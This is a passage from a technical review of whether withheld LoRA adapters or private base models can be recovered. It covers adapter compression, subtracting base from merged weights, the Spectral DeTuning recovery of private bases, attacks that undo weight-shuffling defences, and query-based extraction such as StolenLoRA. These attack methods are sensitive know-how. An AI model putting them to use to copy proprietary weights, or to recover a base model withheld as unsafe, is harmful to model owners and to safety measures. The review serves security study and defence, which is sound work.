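| 100,352 | 92.8% | 78.0% | 16.7% | 60.0% | 54.6% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 20.0% | 62.5% | 55.2% |

Here the untrained model scored 88.2 percent on GSM8K instead of 76, perhaps because of a different prompt format, and training the 13 parameters added only 3.6 points. The harder tests are better evidence. Averaged over all six, training 13 parameters gave about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training 196 gave 87 percent.

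### Other models and other subjects

The result is weaker for Llama. Morris and colleagues found that Llama 3 models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen2.5 models to perform equally well. Llama reached 85 percent on GSM8K with 500 trained parameters but barely improved with fewer than five. Among three-billion-weight models with 100 trained parameters each, Qwen averaged 74 percent and Llama scored 60 percent.

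Qwen's pretraining may explain the difference. Its developers included data that improved its mathematics, which is why Thinking Machines used Llama for its experiments with MATH and GSM8K. Some researchers suspect that Qwen had also seen questions similar to those in the tests. If so, training the 13 numbers may have needed to add less. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the model and that training mostly changed its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. They found that within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get within 5 percent of full fine-tuning.

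Their experiments covered only mathematics. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, extended TinyLoRA to programming, general knowledge and database queries, using Qwen3.5-4B. They first trained an ordinary rank-64 adapter with reinforcement learning and used the resulting model as a teacher. A copy of the base model with a TinyLoRA adapter then wrote its own answers, and the teacher's predictions provided a training signal at every token. Finally, they rounded each trained number to one of five values, or about 2.3 bits per number. The small adapters kept 84 to 97 percent of the teacher's accuracy.

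Training TinyLoRA this way gave about 10 percent higher rewards than using reinforcement learning directly. Morris and colleagues think supervised training is weaker because it forces a small adapter to store every detail of the example solutions, relevant or not, while in reinforcement learning the irrelevant details vary between attempts and cancel out. The higher rewards complicate this explanation, because the teacher's token-by-token signal is also rich in detail. The important difference may be that the model learned from its own attempts in both successful methods.

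Zhu and colleagues wanted small adapters in order to prove that the models hadn't just memorised their training questions. An update of C bits can't contain the answers to many more than C yes-or-no questions. Their proof turns this into a limit on how far accuracy on new questions from the same source can fall below accuracy on the training questions. The main term is roughly

√(C ln 2 / 2m)

where m is the number of training questions. With 450,000 questions, an update of 5,000 bits gives a possible drop of about 6 percentage points. The 671 million bits of an uncompressed rank-16 adapter would give a figure above 2,000 percentage points, which says nothing. For the real TinyLoRA adapters, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percent above that of the base model. These adapters evidently hold something that works on new questions.

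### The shortest program

A parameter count is a poor way to compare an adapter with a prompt, which has no trained parameters at all. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put them on the same scale. They define the complexity of a task T, at a performance level δ and given a model with weights θ, as

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T

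No method can calculate this length exactly, because there is no general way to rule out a shorter program. Any working program gives an upper limit, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many and kept the best for each length. Some contained a compressed prompt, some contained adapter weights, and others contained compressed training examples and fine-tuned the model on them before answering. The researchers counted each program's script and data towards its length, but not standard software libraries.

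The experiments used three open models that had only been pretrained: SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B. The tasks were GSM8K, English-to-French translation, and following precise instructions. On their own, the models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised Olmo3 32B to 72.2 percent. For translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of similarity to human translations. On the instruction task, every model reached its best score at a little over 10 million bits, or 1.25 MB.

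The shortest programs all contained prompts. Programs with training examples did best at medium lengths, and programs with adapter weights did best only at the longest. So a few hundred bytes of adaptation doesn't have to involve an adapter, and keeping adapters private doesn't stop people from writing a good prompt.

An adapter's training data can also be much smaller than the adapter file. Isambard's tutorial trains an 84 MB adapter on 3,200 public examples. If the examples average 200 tokens and compress to one bit per token, they take up 80 KB, about a thousandth of the adapter's size. Someone with the base model, the examples and the training settings can produce an equivalent adapter without access to the original.

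Post-training by the developer, the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, makes the programs much shorter. The pretrained Olmo3 7B needed 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K and 25 million to reach its best score on the instruction task. After Olmo3's developers had post-trained it, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly helped, because post-training had already put most of the necessary adaptation into the released weights. The post-training data included the training sets for both tasks, so the reduction may be smaller for tasks that a developer hasn't prepared for.

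If people with the released model need only a short program to perform a dangerous task, the withheld adapter contains little of the capability. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured only the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it.

### Directions that many adapters share

Adapters for different tasks may also resemble one another, which would reduce the information specific to each. Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, looked for directions shared by the weights of about 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral 7B. They stacked the weights, subtracted the average and applied a singular value decomposition. A small number of directions accounted for most of the variation. They found similar patterns in image models and in fully fine-tuned language models. They propose that each model architecture has a "universal subspace",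 a limited set of directions in which training tends to move the weights.

*Compress then Serve* (Gabrielsson, 2025) describes a way to exploit the overlap by storing up to 1,000 adapters as one shared set of directions plus a small matrix for each adapter, without losing performance. For large collections, the method first sorts the adapters into groups that compress well together.

However, the amount of overlap varies a lot. *LoRASpace* (Sathiyalogeswaran, De Silva and colleagues, 2026) measured how many directions were needed to preserve 99 percent of a collection's content, as a percentage of its adapters' combined ranks. The figure was about 62 percent for 48 public adapters trained on related language tasks for Flan-T5, a Google language model. It was 96 percent for a collection chosen for its diversity, which is almost no overlap, and 46 to 57 percent for three collections of image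 adapters.

Some of this overlap is unavoidable. A layer that is 4,096 numbers wide has only 4,096 independent directions, so 300 rank-16 adapters, with a combined rank of 4,800, must share some of them. Sathiyalogeswaran and colleagues attribute most of the saving in the image collections to this effect and to weak directions within each adapter that hardly matter. The saving in the Flan-T5 collection reflects real similarity between adapters.

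A shared set of directions would narrow down where a withheld adapter probably lies. Someone trying to reproduce the adapter could then train fewer values, but they would still have to find the right ones. Directions derived from public chatbots and translators might also not cover an adapter for an unusual task.

### A short secret and a trainable one

Morris and colleagues found working values for the TinyLoRA adapter's thirteen 16-bit numbers in an ordinary training run, though finding them by brute force would be as hard as guessing a strong encryption key. The numbers total 208 bits, which allows 2²⁰⁸ or about 4 × 10⁶² combinations. A computer testing a billion billion combinations every second would need more than 10³⁷ years to try them all.

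Training could set these 13 numbers because it provides feedback. Suppose a lock has 13 dials, each with 65,536 positions. If the lock gives no sign until every dial is right, the only way to open it is to try combinations, and there are more than 10⁶² of them. If you can ask whether a dial is too high or too low, 16 questions settle each dial and 208 open the lock. Training on mathematics problems falls between these two cases. Each score is noisy and depends on all 13 numbers together, but the gradient indicates which way to move each one. The GSM8K run used 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each and three passes through the data. That makes 90,000 scored attempts to set 208 bits, which is far more than 208 questions but vastly fewer than 10⁶² combinations.

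Guessing an adapter is also easier than guessing a key of the same length, because a key has only one correct value, while many combinations could make the model behave well enough. If one combination in a million were good enough, about a million random guesses would find one, however long the file was. Nobody has measured the real fraction, but the compression experiments suggest that it is far larger than for a key. In the experiment by David and colleagues, one-bit compression changed the weights by more than half their size, yet the adapter kept 86 percent of its benefit. If the 13 numbers still worked after each was rounded to one of five values, as the adapters trained by Zhu and colleagues did, there would be only 5¹³, or about 1.2 billion, combinations. Even a single 16-bit parameter improved Qwen's GSM8K score by about 4 points, and someone could test all 65,536 of its possible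 values.

A different adapter of the same length could be practically impossible to reproduce. Suppose an owner trains one that makes the model reply to a certain question with a random 208-bit password. Anyone can test a model's mathematics, but an outsider can't tell a nearly correct password from a completely wrong one, so they have no feedback to train on.

A small file can also be the product of a large search. Zhu and colleagues needed a much bigger adapter to train their small ones, and Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates with three random seeds at each size. Anyone reproducing the work must repeat some of that search, although published settings shorten it. The owner of a tiny adapter is therefore protected when outsiders lack a good enough base model, suitable problems, a way to score the answers, or the skill to run the training.

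### Facts take up space

Skills can fit in very small adapters because the base model supplies most of the content, but facts that the base model can't predict can't be compressed in the same way. A random ten-digit account number contains about 33 bits, so a million of them contain about 33 million bits, and no compression method can store them all reliably in less. At 2 bits per parameter, an adapter would need at least 16.6 million parameters to hold them. The rank-16 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B could hold about 2.5 million account numbers at that rate. TinyLoRA's 13 parameters could hold about 26 bits, which is less than one account number.

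Real collections of facts are partly predictable. A model that knows chemistry can guess much of a laboratory manual, so an adapter only has to store the rest. The saving is small if the base model is weak. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that the pretrained SmolLM3's score on GSM8K kept rising until they allowed programs of about 6.2 GB. That is roughly the size of the whole model, so the last few points came from replacing its weights rather than making a small addition to them.

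Anyone copying a behaviour that consists of unpredictable facts must also obtain at least as many bits as the facts contain. Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong score can't teach a model a million account numbers, because a model that has never seen them will almost never guess one correctly. To get an adapter that contains them, the copier needs 33 million bits from the adapter file, the owner's records, or the answers of a model that already has them.

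## Can a withheld adapter be computed from weights that were released?

An outsider can compute a withheld adapter if the owner has published both the base model and a merged model that contains the adapter. The outsider subtracts the base weights from the merged weights, which requires no training data, no queries and very little computation. An outsider can sometimes compute the adapter even when the base model is private, if the owner has published several fine-tuned versions of it. If the owner has published only the base model, the adapter cannot be computed from it.

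### Subtracting the base model

Subtracting each base matrix W from its merged counterpart W' leaves the weight update:

W' − W = (α/r)BA = ΔW

Since BA has rank at most r, the difference between the merged and base matrices does too. For example, the earlier rank-1 adapter has detector (1, 0, 1) and output direction (1, 2, 0). If the base matrix has rows (−1, 1, 1), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0), the merged matrix has rows (0, 1, 2), (2, 0, 3) and (1, 0, 0). Both matrices have rank 3, so neither alone shows any sign of a small adapter. Their difference has rows (1, 0, 1), (2, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 0), which are all multiples of (1, 0, 1), so its rank is 1.

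The singular value decomposition turns this difference back into an adapter. The difference has one nonzero singular value, √10 or about 3.16, which is the length of the output direction (√5) times the length of the detector (√2). *PHLoRA* (Vasani, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2025) splits each singular value evenly between its two directions by multiplying both by its square root. Here that gives an output direction of about (0.795, 1.591, 0) and a detector of about (1.257, 0, 1.257). For the input (2, 5, 1), the new detector gives 3.77 instead of 3, but the output direction is shorter by the same factor, so the output still changes by (3, 6, 0).

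For a real model, the copier repeats this for every adapted matrix, which free software already does. Gauthier-Caron (2024) announced the feature for MergeKit, a popular model-merging toolkit, in *Use MergeKit to Extract LoRA Adapters from any Fine-Tuned Model*. Invoke AI's *Model Merging* page lists a script for image models, with a warning that the extracted adapter loses some quality.

The merged model already has the capability, so extracting the adapter mainly makes that capability portable. Someone who extracts the adapter can strengthen or weaken its effect, serve it alongside other adapters, or add it to a different fine-tune of the same base model.

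### Why the original A and B don't matter

The copier can't tell which pair of matrices the owner trained. For any invertible r by r matrix R,

(BR)(R⁻¹A) = BA

as *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (2024) notes. At rank 1, R is just a nonzero number, so doubling B and halving A leaves the product unchanged. At rank 16, R has 256 entries, and the owner's pair is one of infinitely many. The copier also can't separate the constant α/r from the product BA.

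None of this protects the owner, because only the product of the two adapter matrices affects the model. *W2T* (2026) proves that all pairs with the same product share one singular value decomposition, apart from changes of sign and rotations among equal singular values. Two copiers who start with different versions of the same adapter can therefore reduce them to the same standard form.

### Further training after the merge

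An owner might merge the adapter into the model and then continue training all the weights. Subtracting the base weights then gives the adapter's update plus a second, full-rank update, and the copier has no general way to separate the two. But the copier usually wants the combined capability, and the total difference contains all of it.

The difference between the fine-tuned and base weights may also compress well. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) reports that updates from full fine-tuning have a few strong directions and many weak ones. In one small Qwen model, the strongest direction held 4.2 percent of an update's energy (the sum of its squared singular values), compared with 0.6 percent for a random matrix of the same shape.

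Vasani and colleagues extracted adapters from fully fine-tuned versions of Amazon's Nova models. At rank 32, the adapters kept only 35 to 44 percent of the energy, yet most scores barely changed. Nova Lite scored 63.4 percent on medical exam questions after full fine-tuning and 64.1 percent with the extracted adapter. Nova Pro lost more on TAT-QA, a set of questions about financial reports, where the test was stricter and answers had to match the reference exactly. It scored 62.5 percent after full fine-tuning, 55.2 percent with the rank 32 adapter and 61.0 percent with the rank 512 adapter. The unadapted models scored close to zero on both tests because the prompts didn't specify an answer format, so some of what the extracted adapters preserved was formatting.

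### Rounding and quantisation

So far the arithmetic has been exact, but published weights are rounded. BF16, a common 16-bit format, can represent 1 and 1.0078 but nothing in between. If an adapter moves a weight from 1 to 1.003, the merged file still contains 1. If it moves the weight to 1.005, the file contains 1.0078.

In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026), Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan measured the loss for a rank-32 adapter on a 120-billion-weight Nemotron model from NVIDIA. The adapter was unusually weak, at about 0.009 percent of the size of the weights it modified. These are the results of merging it into two published versions of the model:

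| Format of the merged weights | Size of the change that remained, relative to the trained update |
|---|---|
| BF16 | 34% |
| Mixed 8-bit and 4-bit version, all adapted weights | 7% |
| 4-bit weights within the mixed version | 0% |

Even the part of the change that remained in BF16 had a cosine similarity of only 0.26 with the trained update (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Someone who tried to copy the adapter by subtracting the base weights would recover this distorted change instead of the owner's adapter.

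However, rounding also damages the published model. Sandha and colleagues trained an ordinary adapter on the same data and merged it into the model's BF16 weights. The merged model solved 63.5 percent of the tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and the base model solved 63.3 percent under the same conditions. The rounded release had lost the skill, so there was nothing useful to extract. When they instead rounded the weights at every training step, so that training could account for the rounding error, the released model solved 69.1 percent. Subtracting the base weights from the released weights recovers that model's change exactly. The change is no longer low-rank, but it affects only about 2.6 percent of the adapted weights, so someone copying it can store it as a list of changed weights.

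An owner can therefore keep something back by publishing a badly rounded merge and running the precise adapter privately, but only by making the public model worse. Rounding also matters less for larger updates. For twelve official pairs of models before and after fine-tuning, Altaf estimated what share of each update's directions was stronger than rounding alone could produce. The share was at least 91 percent in nine of the pairs, but 13 and 3 percent in the two weakest updates, which came from the last stages of training OLMo 2 1B.

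Rounding also causes damage in video models. *Sol-H3* (2026), a paper on faster video generation, reports that merging an adapter into BF16 weights changed the model's first prediction by 35 percent, compared with running the adapter separately. With 32-bit merged weights, the difference was 6 percent.

A copier can also add error by subtracting a base model in the wrong format. If the merged model has 4-bit weights and the copier subtracts a 16-bit base, the result includes the rounding error of every weight, which may be much larger than the update. If the copier first rounds the base model in the same way, most of the unchanged weights cancel.

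### An unknown or disguised base model

Subtraction also fails if the copier uses the wrong base model, and the mistake can be hard to notice. Altaf found that the released OLMo 2 1B fine-tune had a cosine similarity of 0.00 with the main published version of its supposed base, so the two sets of weights were unrelated. The fine-tune had a similarity of 0.995 with a separately published checkpoint from an earlier stage of training. Subtracting the wrong base still produced a difference with singular values much like those of a real fine-tuning update. Checking the similarity of the weights before subtracting would catch the error.

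An owner could refuse to name the base model, or name the wrong one. HyperWrite, for example, presented Reflection-70B as a fine-tune of Llama 3.1 70B, but Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) report in *Origin Tracer* that it came from Llama 3 70B Instruct. Their method feeds the same inputs to matching layers of two models and checks whether the difference in the attention layers has low rank, which also reveals the adapter's rank. It identified the fine-tuning in all 31 open models they tested, even after they disguised the weights. However, it assumes that the adapter left the MLP matrices unchanged, and Thinking Machines found that adapters work best when they include those matrices.

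Disguising the weights is a more active defence. An owner can shuffle the units inside an MLP layer and reorder the next matrix to match. The model still gives the same answers, but subtracting the public base produces nonsense because the rows don't correspond. Owners can apply other reversible transformations to the attention matrices.

Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging*, showed how to undo this. Fine-tuning changes weights so little that a shuffled row still closely resembles the public row it came from. Their attack matches each shuffled row to the most similar public row and restores the original order. For attention weights, it calculates the transformation that brings the disguised matrix closest to the public one. They tested the attack by combining image models fine-tuned for eight tasks. Average accuracy was 67.2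 percent with undisguised models, 5.5 percent with models protected by a defence called Params, and 66.4 percent after the attack. Against another defence, MergeBarrier, the attack raised accuracy from 29.3 to 60.8 percent.

The row matching is provably exact if the fine-tuning update is small enough. The guarantee for attention is much weaker because it allows an error as large as the update itself. The public base weights would meet that bound without recovering any of the update, so the accuracy figures are better evidence. Guo and colleagues also propose pushing the attention weights away from the base model during fine-tuning as a countermeasure, which defeated their own attack with little loss of accuracy.

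### Recovering a private base model

A developer might keep a base model private but publish several merged models built on it, for example because it regards the base as unsafe and releases only versions with safety training. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) showed that outsiders can sometimes compute the private base from the published models.

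For a given layer, each published matrix is W'ᵢ = W + Mᵢ, where W is the same in every model and Mᵢ is model i's low-rank update. One published matrix isn't enough to recover W, because subtracting any low-rank matrix from it gives a possible W. Subtracting one published matrix from another gives M₁ − M₂, but many pairs of updates have that same difference. Additional models rule out more of the wrong candidates for W.

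The method, Spectral DeTuning, looks for the W and the low-rank updates that together best reproduce all the published matrices:

1. Average the published matrices to get a first estimate of W.
2. Subtract the estimate from each published matrix, and keep only the r strongest pieces of the result's singular value decomposition. This estimates each Mᵢ.
3. Subtract each estimated Mᵢ from its published matrix, and average what remains to get a better estimate of W.
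4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop improving.

Recovery can be slow and inaccurate at high ranks, so the program starts at rank 1 and raises the rank whenever progress stalls. In the Stable Diffusion experiment, raising the rank gradually increased the share of layers recovered to high precision from about 40 to 98 percent. The method handles each layer independently and never runs the model. Recovering Mistral 7B took less than five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards.

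Horwitz and colleagues used public base models so they could check their results. They measured error as the base-10 logarithm of the mean squared error in the weights, averaged over layers. A value of −16 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.00000001 per weight.

| Base model | Fine-tunes used | Rank | Error of a single fine-tune | Error of their average | Error after Spectral DeTuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
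| ViT (image classifier) | 5 | 16 | −4.6 | −5.2 | −15.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (image generator) | 5 | 32 | −6.9 | −7.5 | −17.8 |
| Mistral 7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 12 | 64 | −8.7 | −9.3 | −16.5 |
| Mistral 7B, after preference training | 8 | 64 | −9.9 | −10.8 | −22.1 |

The Stable Diffusion adapters came from a public marketplace. In the published examples, the recovered Mistral model's answers matched the original's almost word for word. Averaging logarithms makes the results look more uniform than they are, because the few layers where recovery failed have little effect on the average. For one set of Stable Diffusion models, the plain mean squared error was only about 45 times lower than for the simple average of the fine-tunes, but the images were still nearly the same as the original model's.

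The attacker doesn't need to know the adapters' ranks in advance. The difference between two fine-tunes has a rank of at most the sum of their adapters' ranks, and comparing every pair gave the right ranks in hundreds of tests. The same comparison also identifies a model built on a different base, because its difference from the others has full rank. After recovering W, the attacker can subtract it from each published model to get that model's adapter.

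Spectral DeTuning fails when the rank is too high for the number of fine-tunes. With ViT, the error was about −15.6 at rank 8 but −4.8 at rank 32, little better than using a fine-tune unchanged. A second set of runs, which the paper also labels as using five fine-tunes, reached −9.6 at rank 32. The method isn't designed for fully fine-tuned models, whose updates have full rank. Rounding also limits its accuracy. Storing a weight of 0.02 in BF16 leaves a squared error of around 10⁻⁹, so errors as low as those in the table require more precise files. *LoREnc* (2026) presents a scheme for protecting base models and adapters, which resisted the attack in the paper's own tests.

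The attack also can't undo a change that all the published models share. If a developer gives the base model one round of safety training and then builds every public version on the result, the method recovers the safety-trained model rather than the original. Horwitz and colleagues knew of no family of leading models in 2024 that met all the conditions for the attack, though they expected such releases to appear.

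### Which published files reveal the missing one

Rounding permitting, the possible combinations are:

| Published | Withheld | What an outsider can compute |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and merged model | Adapter | The adapter's weight update |
| Merged model and adapter | Base model | The base model |
| Enough low-rank merged models on one private base | Base model and adapters | The base model, then each adapter's weight update |
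| One merged model on a private base | Base model and adapter | Neither |
| Base model and adapters trained separately for other tasks | Adapter | Nothing specific to the withheld adapter |
| Base model only | Adapter | Nothing specific to the withheld adapter |

The last case is safe because the base weights existed before the adapter and training the adapter didn't change them. The published weights are equally consistent with every update matrix of the right shape, so more computing power wouldn't help recover the missing one.

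This protection ends once the owner publishes anything computed with the adapter. A company might keep an adapter private for a year, then build its next public model from the merged weights. Subtracting the old base model from the new one would give the adapter's update mixed with the company's later changes. Publishing an average of two merged models would reveal half the sum of their updates, which a copier could double and use without separating them. A hosted model's answers also depend on the adapter, and a copier can collect them without seeing any weights.

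## Can an adapter be copied by querying the model that uses it?

Anyone who can query a hosted model can try to train a copy of its adapter on the model's answers, a method researchers call extraction. It works best when the copier has the owner's base model and the service returns detailed scores. It can also work when the service returns only text, but the copier then learns less from each answer.

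### Fitting a substitute to the answers

The copier sends N inputs, x₁ to x_N, to the victim model F and records the answers. The copier then trains a substitute F' to give similar answers by minimising

D(F(x₁), F'(x₁)) + D(F(x₂), F'(x₂)) + … + D(F(x_N), F'(x_N))

where D measures how far apart two answers are. The owner may limit N, which is the query budget. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) defines extraction this way for language models in general, where the copier can train any kind of substitute. Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *StolenLoRA*, narrowed the definition to adapters. Their substitute is a frozen public base model with a new LoRA adapter, and the copier trains only the adapter.

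An adapter is much easier to copy if the copier knows the base model. To copy a rank-16 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B, the copier has to fit about 42 million weights instead of eight billion, and starts with a model that already writes fluent text. The copier can also run the base model on the same inputs as the adapted model to find out what the adapter changed.

### What each kind of answer reveals

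A service might return hidden representations, the logits for every possible output, only the top few scores, or only the final label or text. Each generally gives a copier less information than the one before.

Suppose the rank-1 adapter from the earlier examples modifies the last layer of a customer-service classifier, whose three outputs are the logits for "refund request", "complaint" and "other". For the input (1, 5, 1), the base model's logits are (5, 1, 1) and the adapted model's are (7, 5, 1). A copier who sees all the logits can subtract the base model's from the adapted model's and get (2, 4, 0), which is twice the adapter's output direction. If the service returns only the top score, the copier sees that "refund request" rose by 2 but learns little about the other two logits. If it returns only the label, the copier can't tell whether the adapter did anything, because both models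 answer "refund request".

The copier learns more from a label when the adapter changes it. For the input (3, 2, 1), the base model's logits are (0, 1, 3) and the adapted model's are (4, 9, 3), so the label changes from "other" to "complaint". The copier can then tell that the adapter raised "complaint" by at least 2 more than "other", but not that the difference was 8. Labels are therefore most useful near the boundary between two answers, and the copier has to use queries to find those boundaries.

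Generated text reveals only the model's choice of each token, but a long answer contains hundreds of choices. At about one bit per token, the rough figure for training text, a 500-token answer gives someone copying the adapter about 500 bits, compared with at most one bit from a yes-or-no label.

### Copying image classifiers with 10,000 queries

Wang and colleagues tested extraction on image classifiers. Each victim was ViT-Base, a public vision model, with a rank-4 adapter for recognising birds, everyday objects, indoor scenes, food or flowers. The copier knew the names of the categories but had none of the training pictures. A language model wrote varied descriptions of each category, and an image generator turned them into pictures. The copier first trained a substitute model on some of these pictures, using the category names as labels. The copier then queried the victim with new pictures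 for which the substitute's prediction had low confidence or differed from the intended label.

The success rate is the substitute's accuracy divided by the victim's. For indoor scenes, the substitute was right 82.6 percent of the time and the victim 85.5 percent, for a success rate of 96.6 percent. The table gives the success rates for this method and for KnockoffNets, an older attack that queries the victim with ordinary photographs from the web. Both attacks used 10,000 queries.

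| Task | Victim's accuracy | KnockoffNets, same base | StolenLoRA, same base | KnockoffNets, different base | StolenLoRA, different base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 88.1% | 80.5% | 83.1% | 7.7% | 56.9% |
| Everyday objects | 94.5% | 90.7% | 94.5% | 43.8% | 68.8% |
| Indoor scenes | 85.5% | 92.6% | 96.6% | 48.9% | 76.1% |
| Food | 91.1% | 90.6% | 88.5% | 15.9% | 48.9% |
| Flowers | 98.7% | 77.3% | 88.7% | 14.4% | 62.0% |

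The main method's success rate was 49 to 76 percent with a different base model. The paper's abstract gives 96.6 percent "even in cross-backbone scenarios", meaning with a different base model, but that result came from the same base model.

With the same base, the older attacks did nearly as well as the new one, and KnockoffNets did better on food. Two others, ActiveThief and E³, which choose their photographs more carefully, had success rates of 79 to 95 percent with the same base and 17 to 65 percent with a different one. Sharing a base apparently raised the success rates considerably, but the different base was trained on a smaller, unlabeled image collection and may have been a worse starting point. A fifth attack, DFME, trains an image generator from scratch and never exceeded 3.2 percent. Attacks of that kind can need millions of queries.

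A high success rate doesn't prove that the copier needed the victim's answers. The category names already provided a label for every generated picture, and the published comparison doesn't include a substitute trained on those labels alone. Two models can also be equally accurate but make different mistakes, so agreement between the substitute and the victim is a better measure of copying than the success rate.

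Hiding the victim's probabilities gave the owner only modest protection. In a simpler version of the attack, which queries the victim about generated pictures without selecting among them, the substitute bird classifier was 75.4 percent accurate when trained on the victim's probabilities and 67.0 percent accurate when trained on its labels alone. With a different base model, labels sometimes worked better than probabilities. Wang and colleagues suggest that the labels kept the substitute from fitting the artificial pictures too closely.

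The same paper also tests a defence in which the owner trains two accurate adapters whose output probabilities differ as much as possible, and the service picks one at random for each query. With the same base model, this reduced the accuracy of KnockoffNets' bird substitute from 70.9 to 20.8 percent. The paper's main method lost only 9.6 percent, because it selects its queries and corrects doubtful labels during training. The defence also has a drawback for honest customers, who may get different answers when they repeat a question.

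### Copying an adapter while helping to train it

Hosted services rarely return hidden representations, but a company that helps train someone else's adapter may see them. *VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies a provider that owns an adapter and a data owner with private examples to train it on. Neither wants to show the other what it has. Three earlier protocols hide the examples from the provider but show the data owner some results computed with the adapter. SAP reveals hidden representations, while PrivTuner and SecP-Tuning reveal logits.

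Xie and colleagues showed that a data owner who follows the protocol can copy the adapter from these results. The data owner trains a new adapter of the same shape until its hidden representations or logits match those the protocol revealed. They tested the attack on RoBERTa-large, an open-weight language model from 2019, with a rank-4 adapter on 16 attention matrices. For most tasks, the provider had already trained the adapter on 4,000 of its own examples.

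The comparison includes a local model, which the data owner trains without the protocol on its own 16 examples per category. The table shows agreement with the provider's adapter after one training step. The hidden representations came from SAP and the logits from PrivTuner.

| Task | Local model | Hidden representations of 32 examples | Logits of 32 examples | Logits with 512 public sentences added |
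|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 90.6% | 99.2% | 93.2% | 97.8% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 92.2% | 99.5% | 93.8% | 98.3% |
| News topics (AG News) | 89.8% | 98.6% | 90.0% | 95.3% |
| Whether one sentence implies another (RTE) | 72.4% | 93.0% | 66.7% | 87.8% |

The 99.2 percent agreement should be compared with the local model's, because two good classifiers agree most of the time on an easy task even if neither copied the other. The local model disagreed with the original on 9.4 percent of film reviews, while the copy made using hidden representations disagreed on 0.8 percent, so the representations did reveal the adapter. Logits from 32 examples helped much less, and on the hardest task the resulting copy agreed with the original less often than the local model did. The copier needed the 512 extra sentences to get a clear advantage from logits. Xie and colleagues summarise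 the logit results as about 94 percent, which is roughly the larger attack's lowest score on the three easier tasks across both protocols that reveal logits.

The difference comes from how much data the copier gets from each batch. A two-way classifier gives two logits per example, or 64 for a batch of 32. A hidden representation in RoBERTa-large has 1,024 numbers for each token, so even one token per example would give 32,768. That is fewer than the adapter's 131,072 weights, but the copier only has to find an update that behaves like the original.

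### Training on secret shares

To prevent this attack, Xie and colleagues run all of training under secure multi-party computation, a set of techniques for computing on data that no participant can see. Each party holds one share of every secret number, and the shares add up to that number. For example, 7 might be split into 5,021 and −5,014. Real shares are random numbers in a fixed range, so a party learns nothing about the secret number from its own share. The parties can add shared numbers without communicating, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them.

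VeilTune works like this:

1. The data owner runs the lower layers of the public model, which have no adapter, on its own computer. It then splits the resulting hidden representations into shares.
2. The provider splits its adapter into shares.
3. The two computers calculate the logits, the errors and the new adapter weights on shares. Neither sees any of these values.
4. After the last step, the data owner sends its shares of the adapter to the provider, who can then read the finished weights.

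The computers store values with a fixed number of binary places, and shortening a product to fit has a small chance of causing a large error, about 2³² in the stored value. One training step involves millions of products, so the protocol checks whether any gradient is implausibly large and cancels the step if so, without either party learning the result of the check. It cancelled about 10 percent of steps on film reviews and half on the longer business reviews. Keeping the faulty steps reduced accuracy on RTE from 65.7 to 52.7 percent, close to guessing.

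| Task | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, VeilTune | Time on a fast local network | Data sent by each party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 86.7% | 86.4% | 2.5 hours | 3.9 TB |
| Yelp | 92.0% | 90.3% | 11.8 hours | 20.5 TB |
| AG News | 87.6% | 87.0% | 6.1 hours | 10.7 TB |
| RTE | 66.5% | 65.0% | 6.5 hours | 11.4 TB |

These accuracies are close to those of ordinary training, and 5.3 points higher on average than SecP-Tuning's. Training is still very slow for only 32 or 64 examples. The Isambard tutorial allows about 15 minutes to train a model more than twenty times larger on 3,200 examples. Over a slower connection of 200 megabits per second, VeilTune would need 28 hours for film reviews and 126 hours for business reviews. The protocol also depends on an outside party to supply random numbers without colluding with either side.

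VeilTune protects the adapter only during training. Its security proof covers what the data owner sees in the protocol, and Xie and colleagues exclude attacks that need only the finished adapter. If the provider offers the adapted model as a service that returns logits, any customer can submit a few hundred sentences and fit a copy of the adapter to the logits, much as the data owner did in the attack on PrivTuner. To prevent that, the provider would have to restrict the service.

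### Identifying an adapter from its answers

An outsider might also try to work out how an adapter was built before copying it. In *When Do PEFT Adaptations Leak Structure?*, Yao, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is possible and whether it helps with copying. (PEFT, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, includes LoRA and other small adapters.) They sent the same inputs to an adapted model and its public base, recorded the differences between the answers, and trained a classifier to infer the adapter's type and approximate rank. They had trained all the adapted models they attacked themselves.

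With full logits, the classifier identified the type of adapter in 8 of 12 trials on one language model and 21 of 24 on another. Guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. Rank was harder to infer. The classifier chose the correct range out of three in 8 of 9 trials on one combination of model and task, but in only 4 of 9 on another, which could be chance.

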